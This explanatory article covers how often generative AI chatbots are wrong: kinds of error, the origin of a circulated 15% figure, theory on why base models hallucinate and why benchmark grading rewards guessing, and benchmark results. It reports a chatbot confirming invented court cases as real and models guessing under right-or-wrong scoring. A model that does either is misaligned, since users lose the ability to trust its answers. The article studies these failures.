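# How often generative AI is wrong, and whether it can tell

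## What counts as an error and what the 15% figure means

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images or computer code in answer to a request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a language model, a program fitted to the statistical patterns of a very large body of writing. People use chatbots to look things up, summarise documents, write software and, increasingly, do scientific work. The answers read well and are often right, but some are wrong, and the wording usually doesn't show which. There is no agreed error rate, though a figure of roughly 15% has circulated since ChatGPT's first weeks.

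### How a model writes a sentence

A language model computes what is likely to come next in a text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns the tokens into numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them to another layer that does the same. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. It then runs the calculation again, repeating this a hundred or more times to write a paragraph.

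Citizens and Technology Lab's *Statistical Inference and (In)correctness* (2026) explains that developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its guesses match the training examples as closely as possible on average. The essay, written by a scientific consultant, treats "on average" as the most important part of that description, because a model with the best average will be slightly off most of the time and badly off now and then.

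Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. Nearly all the probability falls on one token. Now suppose the user asks for the birthday of a private person who appears nowhere in the training text. Infobae's *El motivo por el que la IA todavía no puede reemplazarte* (2026) uses this example: the probability spreads over many possible words, and the program picks one anyway. Out comes "14 March", in the same grammar and the same tone as "Paris". The two calculations did differ, since one set of probabilities had a sharp peak and the other was nearly flat, but the reader gets only the words. (A sharp peak is no guarantee either. If the training text repeats a popular misconception often enough, the peak will sit on the misconception.)

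Developers have been open about this. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told Fortune (2023) that models are "designed to predict the next word" and would do so inaccurately at some rate. Chatbots have since gained web search and other tools that give the model relevant documents before it answers. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) accepts that such retrieval improves accuracy but expects false output to persist as long as models write by predicting the next word. Shao also distinguishes these falsehoods from lies and propaganda because they involve no intention to deceive.

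### Kinds of error

In the broad sense, an error is any output, or any claim within one, that is false, is not supported by the source it should be based on, or fails to solve the task. These are different kinds of failure, and a test for one can miss the others.

The clearest kind of error is a factual error, a false statement about the world. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken such pictures in 2004, and the telescope didn't launch until 2021.

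Unfaithfulness is a conflict with a given source. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. Claude wrote that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It did not look at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. An unfaithful summary can still be true, if it adds a true fact missing from the original. A summary can also be faithful but false, because the source itself contains the false claim. For example, Shao recounts that one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

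Fabrication means presenting a study, quotation, court ruling or other source that does not exist. In June 2023 a New York judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six non-existent rulings. One of the lawyers had got them from ChatGPT. Infobae reports that when the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered yes.

A text can contain a reasoning error even if all its facts are correct. The conclusion may not follow from the facts, or the method may not fit the problem. Infobae's *Qué hace realmente la inteligencia artificial cuando responde, según diversos estudios* (2026) describes research in which models stated correct principles but did not apply them consistently.

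Omissions are the hardest errors to count, because a checker could approve every line of a text that leaves out something important. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a Yale School of Medicine study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, including how long the patient had had symptoms.

Much of this is popularly called "hallucination", but people define the term differently. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* uses it for wrong dates and fabricated citations, but also for overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. A definition from the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, quoted by Infobae, includes logical inconsistency. A narrower definition, a false or invented statement presented as fact, is more practical. It excludes calculation errors and omissions, so a hallucination rate defined this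 way will normally be lower than an error rate for the same set of answers.

### A share of what?

An error rate can be a share of single claims, whole answers or whole documents, so one study can yield several rates. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports three from a 2025 BBC study of chatbots' answers about the news. More than half of the answers had significant errors of some kind. Around a fifth introduced factual mistakes, such as wrong dates, numbers or people. About one in eight of the quotations that the chatbots attributed to BBC articles was altered or invented. None of these is the chatbots' one real error rate, because the first two are shares of answers and the third is a share of quotations.

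Headlines can obscure what an error rate counts. A study by the European Broadcasting Union found serious errors in 45% of AI responses about the news, and at least one issue of any size in 81%. Tom's Guide covered the study under the headline *45% of AI-generated news is wrong, new study warns*. A response with one serious error and nine sound sentences counts in full towards the 45%, but it is not "wrong" in the way the headline suggests.

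Some widely quoted numbers have no denominator. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that identified AI-invented citations, rulings or facts. Infobae reports that it had 16 entries for 2023, 861 for 2025 and 2,199 in total by 16 October 2026. Infobae attributes the rise to heavier use, not worse models. That is plausible, but the count is not enough to settle it because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI in those years.

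Models can also decline to answer, for example with "I don't know". This is abstention, and it splits the error rate in two. Take 100 questions, of which a model answers 40 correctly and 15 wrongly and declines the other 45. It was wrong on 15% of the questions. Of the 55 that it tried to answer, it got 27% wrong, and this second number is the attempted-error rate. Someone who relies on the answers actually given will care about the 27%. (A test can also build abstention into its scoring, with a deduction for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know".)

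### Where the 15% comes from

The earliest traceable statement of the 15% figure is in a press release advertising a product. Got It AI (2023), a Californian company that made chatbots for businesses, announced Truth Checker on 13 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Truth Checker was a second language model meant to catch ChatGPT's false answers before a customer saw them. The press release opened by warning that company chatbots "cannot afford to be wrong 15% to 20% of the time".

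Only the upper end of that range was based on a test, and the release gives no basis for the 15%. Chandra Khatri, a co-founder, said the company had run multi-turn conversations, with changes of topic, about more than 1,000 articles from several knowledge bases. ChatGPT gave incorrect responses to about 20% of the queries, even though the prompt contained all the material needed to answer. The release does not specify how many queries there were, who judged the answers or by what standard.

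Four days later Peter Relan, the company's chairman, repeated the range to a trade site. In BigDATAwire's *Hallucinations, Plagiarism, and ChatGPT* (2023) it comes with the words "roughly speaking", and Relan then drops the lower end himself: ChatGPT does well 80% of the time and makes things up 20% of the time. His example makes the unit clear. Of 100 responses 20 are wrong, the checker spots 18 of them, and accuracy rises to 98%. (Truth Checker withheld the answers it flagged, so if it never flagged a good one, 82 answers would reach the customer and 2 of those, or 2.4%, would be wrong.)

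The figure began as a vendor's estimate, counted per response, for an early version of one product. The accompanying test measured how well ChatGPT answered from documents supplied to it, which is closer to unfaithfulness to a source than to factual error in general. Got It AI also had a checker to sell. These limits don't make the 20% false, but they make it weak evidence for a claim about generative AI in general. An earlier source may exist, but no study that measured a general 15% rate has come to light. Later results sometimes match the number, but they concern other products and other questions. For example, an audit of Google's AI Overviews, covered in La Nación's *Millones de mentiras al día*, found 85% accuracy in its first round.

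Measured error rates vary too widely for one number to represent them. In November 2023 the software company Vectara published a test of how faithfully chatbots summarise. OpenAI's systems invented material around 3% of the time and a Google system 27%, according to The New York Times' *Chatbots may ‘hallucinate’ more often than many realise*, and the researchers thought that rates on other tasks might be higher. AlixPartners' *Why AI Is Still Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives 3% to 14% for the best models on Vectara's benchmark. AlixPartners also cites a study in which ChatGPT invented 69% of the references it proposed, while Shao cites one in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6%, on scientific topics with a broad consensus.

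Blanket statements without a number have the same problem. On 1 December 2026 the French parliamentary channel LCP published a clip in which the neuropsychologist Sylvie Chokron said that an AI answer had a strong chance of being false. Imperatrice (2026), in *Sur LCP, cette neuropsychologue nous explique qu'une réponse d'IA*, objected that she had not specified the question, the model or the tools it can use, and this objection applies equally to the 15% figure.

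### What 15% would mean

Suppose the figure were right. It would still be ambiguous, and the size of the ambiguity is easy to work out.

If 15% of individual claims are wrong and errors are independent (one wrong claim doesn't make the next more or less likely to be wrong), the probability that a text of *n* claims contains no errors is 0.85ⁿ. That is about 44% for five claims and 4% for 20. Nearly every 20-claim text would need correcting, and the average one would contain three errors.

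If 15% of 20-claim texts contain an error, then (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.85, where *p* is the share of claims that are wrong. This gives *p* ≈ 0.008, or about one wrong claim in 120. If instead 15% of all claims are wrong, the error rate per claim is more than eighteen times higher. The sentence "15% of AI output contains errors" could describe either case.

Errors are not independent, although it is convenient to assume they are. They cluster by topic, because models do better where good training text is plentiful, and within a text, because a wrong step early in a derivation spoils the later ones. They can also cluster by the form of the question. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether some 700 hypotheses from research papers were true or false. It was right about 80% of the time overall but, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI with Science?*,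 it labelled the false hypotheses correctly only 16.4% of the time. The versions tested, 3.5 and 5 mini, are well behind the current flagships, so the exact percentages matter less than the imbalance between true and false hypotheses.

That 80% also overstates the model's performance, since random guessing gets half of all true-or-false questions right. Infobae's *La IA saca 'D' al juzgar afirmaciones científicas y médicas* (2026) gives the researchers' score adjusted for guessing as 60%, because the model covered 30 of the 50 points between chance and perfection. Even 60% may be too high. If the 80% and the 16.4% describe the same answers, at most about 24% of the hypotheses were false, and a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%.

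When errors cluster, 20-claim texts with 15% of claims wrong still contain three errors each on average, but the errors fall in fewer texts. For example, three texts in four might cover familiar subjects and have 2% of their claims wrong, while the fourth covers an obscure subject and has 54% wrong. The overall rate is still 15%, but half of all texts contain no errors, compared with 4% if errors were independent. In the extreme case, each text is either wholly right or wholly wrong, and the two readings of 15% coincide.

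| What the 15% counts | How the errors fall | Claims wrong | 20-claim texts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Independently | 15% | 96% |
| Claims | Mostly in one text out of four | 15% | 50% |
| Claims | Whole texts right or wrong | 15% | 15% |
| Texts | Independently | 0.8% | 15% |
| Texts | One error per faulty text | 0.75% | 15% |

Clustering also makes a spot check more informative. If errors were independent, finding one wrong claim would not change how many errors to expect among the other nineteen. In the example with familiar and obscure subjects, finding that one randomly chosen claim is wrong raises the probability that the text is the error-prone kind from 25% to 90%, and the reader should then expect nearly half of the remaining claims to be wrong. Error rates are also harder to measure when errors cluster. A study that treats 100 texts of 20 claims each as 2,000 independent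 observations will overstate the precision of its result.

### How many are wrong, and which ones

An error rate measures how many outputs are wrong, but a user reading one answer needs to know whether that answer is wrong. A chatbot can become more accurate without getting better at flagging its errors, and vice versa. Suppose two chatbots each get 15 of 100 answers wrong. The first gives no warning, while the second marks 20 answers as doubtful, including all 15 errors. A user of the second can check those 20 and trust the rest, but a user of the first has to check all 100.

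Confidence is the probability that an answer is right, either stated in a model's output or computed by researchers from its outputs or internal states. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave every answer 85% confidence and was right 85% of the time would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, and users would learn nothing from its confidence beyond its overall error rate. A model that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but anyone who knew the pattern could identify every error.

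*How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) compares chatbot answers with weather forecasts, which come with probabilities, and experimental results, which come with error bars. A chatbot's answer usually comes with neither, so readers have to judge for themselves whether to doubt it. Illingworth could do this because he had written the paper being summarized. He says that if someone else had written it, the summary alone would have given him no way of knowing whether it was wrong.

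Whether the model could have detected its error is in dispute. Citizens and Technology Lab argues that generative AI is fundamentally unable to tell correct from incorrect, because correctness depends on the user's needs and on the world, which are outside the training data. This argument is persuasive for requests with unstated requirements, such as a request for a building design that doesn't mention the flood plain. It is less persuasive for plain questions of fact, because the model's probabilities are spread over many answers when it invents a birthday but concentrated on one when it answers "Paris". Experiments can measure how closely such differences track the truth.

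## Theory of why models err and guess

A chatbot could avoid ever stating a falsehood by answering every question with "I don't know" or by only reciting sentences from an error-free library. Developers build neither kind, so a theory of error has to explain what goes wrong in the models they do build. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed paper by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argues that the first stage of training makes some errors unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing. Nature published a version in 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

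Training has two stages. Pretraining fits a model to a very large body of text, producing a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

### From writing statements to judging them

The argument about base models starts with sorting statements into true and false, a task that looks easier than writing and that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible falsehoods. Any base model can sort the mixture because it gives every statement a probability. Statements with a probability above some cut-off count as valid, and the rest as invalid. A model that rarely writes falsehoods sorts well this way, so where no sorter can do well, a base model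 will write falsehoods.

The exact result is an inequality:

err ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the base model writes a false statement, and *m* is the share of the mixture that the sorter gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and the cut-off is 1/|E|. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

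The proof deals with the sorter's two kinds of mistake separately. The sorter accepts a false statement only if the model gave it a probability above 1/|E|. Falsehoods fill half of the mixture and are all equally common in it, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the total. The model therefore writes any falsehood the sorter accepts at least twice as often as it appears in the mixture.

Now suppose the sorter rejects some true statements, which make up 30% of the training text and so 15% of the mixture. All of them lie below the cut-off. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's own output also lies below the cut-off. Very little of that output can be true. There are only |V| true statements, and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of the output below the cut-off must be false, so the model's error rate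 is again about double the sorter's.

Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of calibration, but in a weaker sense than agreement between confidence and accuracy. It compares the model with its training text, and only at one cut-off. A model that spread its probability evenly over every plausible string would have a δ of zero and be useless. Pretraining keeps δ small because it searches for changes that make the model fit the training text better. If the model put too little total probability on the statements above the cut-off, scaling up all their probabilities slightly would be such a change.

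A second version of the inequality, for questions and answers, replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. A birthday question has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so this term is about half a percentage point. If the sorter misjudges 10% of birthday statements, a base model with δ near zero must answer at least about 19.5% of birthday questions wrong.

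Sorting can be hard for several reasons, and each corresponds to a type of error. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Other tasks have a pattern that the model is poorly equipped to use. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it processes tokens and not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. Some problems, like decrypting a message without the key, are beyond any feasible computation. Correct spellings are easy to sort from incorrect ones, and base models seldom misspell.

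### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has a single right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. Knowing a million birthdays therefore doesn't help with the next one. They call a question a singleton if it is answered exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

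The singleton rate matters because an estimator due to Alan Turing uses it to predict how often something new will appear. If 20 of the last 100 birds a birdwatcher recorded belonged to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will concern people whose birthday never appeared in the training data. The model has no information about these birthdays. If it has learned to name a date as often as its training text does, it will name one anyway and be wrong 364 times out of 365, so its error rate on birthdays will be roughly 20%.

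The full theorem says that, with 99% probability, the error rate is at least the singleton rate minus three corrections: half a percentage point for birthdays, δ, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term is 0.90, which is too large for the bound to be informative. With a million examples, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, and with 100 million about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that errs at no more than about the singleton rate. It memorises every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses or abstains in the same proportions as the training text. So 20% is close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated base model could achieve, and a real one may do worse.

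The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern people mentioned once, and the other 800 concern 100 people mentioned eight times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although two-thirds of the people are singletons. The predicted error rate assumes that questions mention people in the same proportions as the training data. Users who ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them will see more errors.

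The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods and that there is only one way to state each fact. The authors point out that dropping either assumption should raise the error rate. The assumption that facts are independent matters more, because dropping it can lower the error rate. Many facts are partly predictable from others. For example, a surname can help predict a birthplace, and a chemical's structure can help predict its boiling point. A model's error rate on facts like these can be lower than the singleton rate.

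### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" about the birthdays it never saw. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because of how benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, award points. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses will score about 3 points and state about 997 falsehoods, yet rank above a model that always abstains and scores 0.

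This also happens with real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post published with the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. In that comparison, o4-mini was right slightly more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% against 22%) but wrong almost three times as often (75% against 26%).

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers. The grader chooses a confidence threshold *t*, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its average score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *t*, so answering scores better than abstaining only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which must be a slip, because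 a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.) The table shows the average score from answering. Where it is negative, the model does better to abstain.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
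| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The American SAT and GRE once penalized wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams have too. Kalai and colleagues propose similar penalties, but want each question to state its threshold, because otherwise an undisclosed penalty could determine whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. They also want the penalty added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test, however good, would have little influence alongside dozens of tests that reward guessing.

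The mathematics is sound and almost trivial. It identifies the best strategy for a test-taker who wants the highest score. It does not establish whether benchmark grading makes models guess, or how much of the guessing it explains. Those are empirical questions, and the paper does not test them by training one model under both scoring rules. The effect of training incentives may be less consistent than the theory suggests. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found that when training rewards only success at the task, how often a model admits failure varies widely from one training run to the next.

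Most benchmark makers had not adopted penalised scoring when Kalai and colleagues published their paper. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an abstention might get 3 or 4 points and a fair answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would get a perfect calibration score. Two months after Kalai and colleagues' paper, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) listed eight of the same benchmarks as still giving no credit for uncertainty. The GPT-5 system card, from which OpenAI took its SimpleQA figures, separates errors from abstentions, which makes guessing visible but doesn't penalise it. It is unclear whether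 the main leaderboards have changed their scoring since then.

### What the bound leaves out

The birthday result applies only to recalling arbitrary facts, so the count of singletons can't be used to estimate how often a model will produce an invalid derivation or choose a bad statistical test. The general inequality does cover reasoning errors, but calculating a number from it requires knowing how badly the model sorts valid derivations from invalid ones, which is about as hard to measure as the error rate itself. The inequality also treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

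Retrieval undermines the birthday result in a different way. The proof assumes that the model's output is unrelated to the right answer for anyone missing from the training data, which is no longer true if a search engine finds the person's birthday. The incentive argument still holds, because when the search finds nothing, guessing still scores better than abstaining under right-or-wrong grading. Search also helps little with tasks like counting letters.

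The theory's biggest gap is abstention. A model that always says "I don't know" has an error rate of zero, and the inequality still holds because δ is then very large. Strictly, then, the theory implies that a language model cannot be both calibrated to its training text and free of error on facts like birthdays. Post-training deliberately moves a model away from its training text, so the 20% is a prediction about base models, which few people use, not about ChatGPT or Claude.

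### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, had proved an earlier form of the birthday result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That title encouraged the view that hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 paper argues that it is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, it describes a program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, responds "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. OpenAI also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

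Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within the 2023 framework, giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid hallucinating. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data, and prove that a model which innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate. One of the 2023 bounds became uninformative once the training set was large enough, which left some hope that enough text would solve the problem. The new bounds do not depend on the size of the training set, so more data would not solve it.

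These results are compatible with the database counterexample, since a program that only repeats stored answers does not innovate. They also depend on two strong assumptions, that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The first is reasonable, but the second, though fair for birthdays, fails for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce correct sums it never saw. Das and Srivastava cite a more hopeful result from a different setting, a 2024 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a program shown only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually generate new strings that are all valid. But there seems to be a trade-off, since later work summarised by Kalai and colleagues found that for many languages a model that goes beyond its examples must either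 produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

So calling errors "inevitable" is too strong as a general claim. But a model that makes new claims about facts that follow no pattern, with no way to check them, will get some wrong. Its developers can reduce those errors by having it make fewer claims or by giving it a way to check them.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that this still understates the problem. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chatbots, because it only continues text and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. On their account, a low token probability indicates that similar text was rare in training, which is different from recognising ignorance. Better scoring might teach a model to output "I don't know" more often, but the model would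 have no basis for choosing when. They conclude that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination. Their example is their own Licensing Oracle, a program that compares a model's claims with a structured database and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

Parts of this objection are weak. A transformer can produce "I don't know" as it can any other text, and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the SimpleQA questions. The inequality also isn't specific to transformers or next-word prediction. It would apply to any other design that developers fitted to text in the same way, so it is hard to blame one architecture. And the success of an outside checker shows that outside checking works where the database covers the question, but not that no other method could work.

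The objection is stronger about when to abstain. Penalised scoring helps only if the model has some internal signal that separates the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments that found such signals. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that the signals reflect how common similar text was in the training data rather than whether the answer is true. Both could be right, because common text is true more often than invented text. The signals would then help with most questions but mislead on popular misconceptions.

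### Why reinforcement learning can damage calibration

Even if a base model has a useful signal of this kind, post-training may distort it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), by Xie, Liu and Yao at Amazon, attributes this distortion to what each stage of training optimises.

Suppose that for some type of question, given everything the model can pick up from the wording, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives A a probability of *q*, the cross-entropy here is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. The model's confidence therefore ends up equal to its chance of being right. Supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on example answers, minimises the same quantity and should have the same effect.

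Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward instead. With 1 point for a right answer, the expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest when *q* = 1. The model then always answers A, which raises its accuracy from 58% (when it picked A 70% of the time) to 70%, but it is now overconfident because it gives A a probability of 100%. In the common algorithms PPO and GRPO, each update raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected, so even a slight advantage can build up over many updates until the model is almost certain. According to Xie and colleagues, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, has a similar effect because it rewards widening the gap between the two regardless of how probable either should be.

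The argument is informal, and both halves need assumptions. Pretraining produces calibrated answers only if the training text is representative of the task, and text that repeats a popular misconception is not. The reinforcement learning half assumes that the reward doesn't depend on confidence and that nothing else constrains the probabilities. Some training recipes penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and a strong enough penalty would keep *q* below 1. An overconfident model can also still discriminate between its right and wrong answers.

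OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 fit the theory, showing good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The experiment by Xie and colleagues supports the theory less directly than they suggest. Their starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and a further round, using GRPO, slightly reduced its calibration error. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the error far more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that supervised fine-tuning repairs calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it.

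If the theory is right, penalised scoring would fix only part of the problem. Suppose developers used it as the training reward, with a 3-point deduction for wrong answers. The model would score best by always abstaining when its best answer is 70% likely to be right and always answering when it is 80% likely. Users could then take any answer as a sign of at least 75% confidence, as Kalai and colleagues want. But training would still push the model's probabilities towards 0 and 1, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right would look as certain as one with a 99% chance.

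## Benchmark tests of how often models are wrong

The theory sets a lower limit on the error rate of base models but gives no error rate for the chatbots people use. Researchers measure chatbots' error rates with benchmarks. A factual benchmark is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. Each model answers the questions under the same conditions, a grader compares its answers with the key, and the benchmark's makers publish the share it got right. Some also publish the shares it got wrong and declined to answer.

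### How the choice of questions sets the error rate

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short questions on subjects such as science, technology, history and entertainment. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave each question a single, indisputable answer to make grading easy. According to *SimpleQA*, a summary of their paper, human trainers wrote the questions while browsing the web, and two trainers had to reach the same answer independently.

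Wei and colleagues made the test hard on purpose by having its writers look for questions that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, tended to get wrong. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models of 2024, both scored below 40% on the finished test.

The error rate on such a benchmark depends heavily on how its questions were selected. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the benchmark's makers keep the 50 it missed and 50 it got right, its error rate rises from 5% to 50%, though the model hasn't changed. The selection also makes later models look better by comparison, because the makers picked questions to match the old model's weaknesses, and a new model's weaknesses will be slightly different.

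Tools also affect scores. Kalai and colleagues mention that some models, which they don't name, get close to 100% on SimpleQA. These models probably have web search, since a short question with one indisputable answer is easy to look up.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

Developers sometimes include scores on tests like this in system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA comes from the 2025 GPT-5 system card.

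| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Attempted-error rate | 54% | 76% |
| Score with 1 point off for a wrong answer | −4 | −51 |

The last two rows follow from the first three. Out of 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48 and got 26 of them wrong (54%), while o4-mini attempted 99 and got 75 wrong (76%). A leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would put o4-mini first by two percentage points and would not show this difference. o4-mini got 2 more questions right but 49 more wrong, so deducting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

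If the two models have about the same knowledge (a guess, since they are different models), abstaining gave gpt-5-thinking-mini about 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. It would then have gotten nearly all the questions it declined wrong, so it must have had some usable signal of which answers were likely to be wrong. The signal was far from perfect, because more than half of the answers it did give were wrong. Both are small models from 2025, and the comparison is more useful as a lesson in scoring than as a measure of current chatbots.

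### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark whose main score penalizes wrong answers. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 point for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining. The net score is the total per 100 questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. Under these rules, a model raises its expected score by answering only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

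*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revise or discard the ambiguous ones. For example, many cases have addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, so GPT-5 narrowed a question on that subject to a 2020 Privy Council case. The team tested the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult.

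The models answer from memory, without web search. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't state the penalty for a wrong answer. At launch, another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer key gives 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly right, and 28.0 counts as wrong.

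Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, which is what a program would score by abstaining on every question. Artificial Analysis' launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), notes that all the other models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, from 36% right and about 31% wrong. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each got 39% right, but got about 39% and 49% wrong, respectively.

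Scores have risen a long way since then. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 soon after the launch, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported scores of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In August, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 43. By 1 November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46.

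The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so any two of these numbers determine the third. The last column below is slightly too high because it leaves out partly right answers.

| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Attempted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | 46% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 13 | 43% |
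| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 39% |
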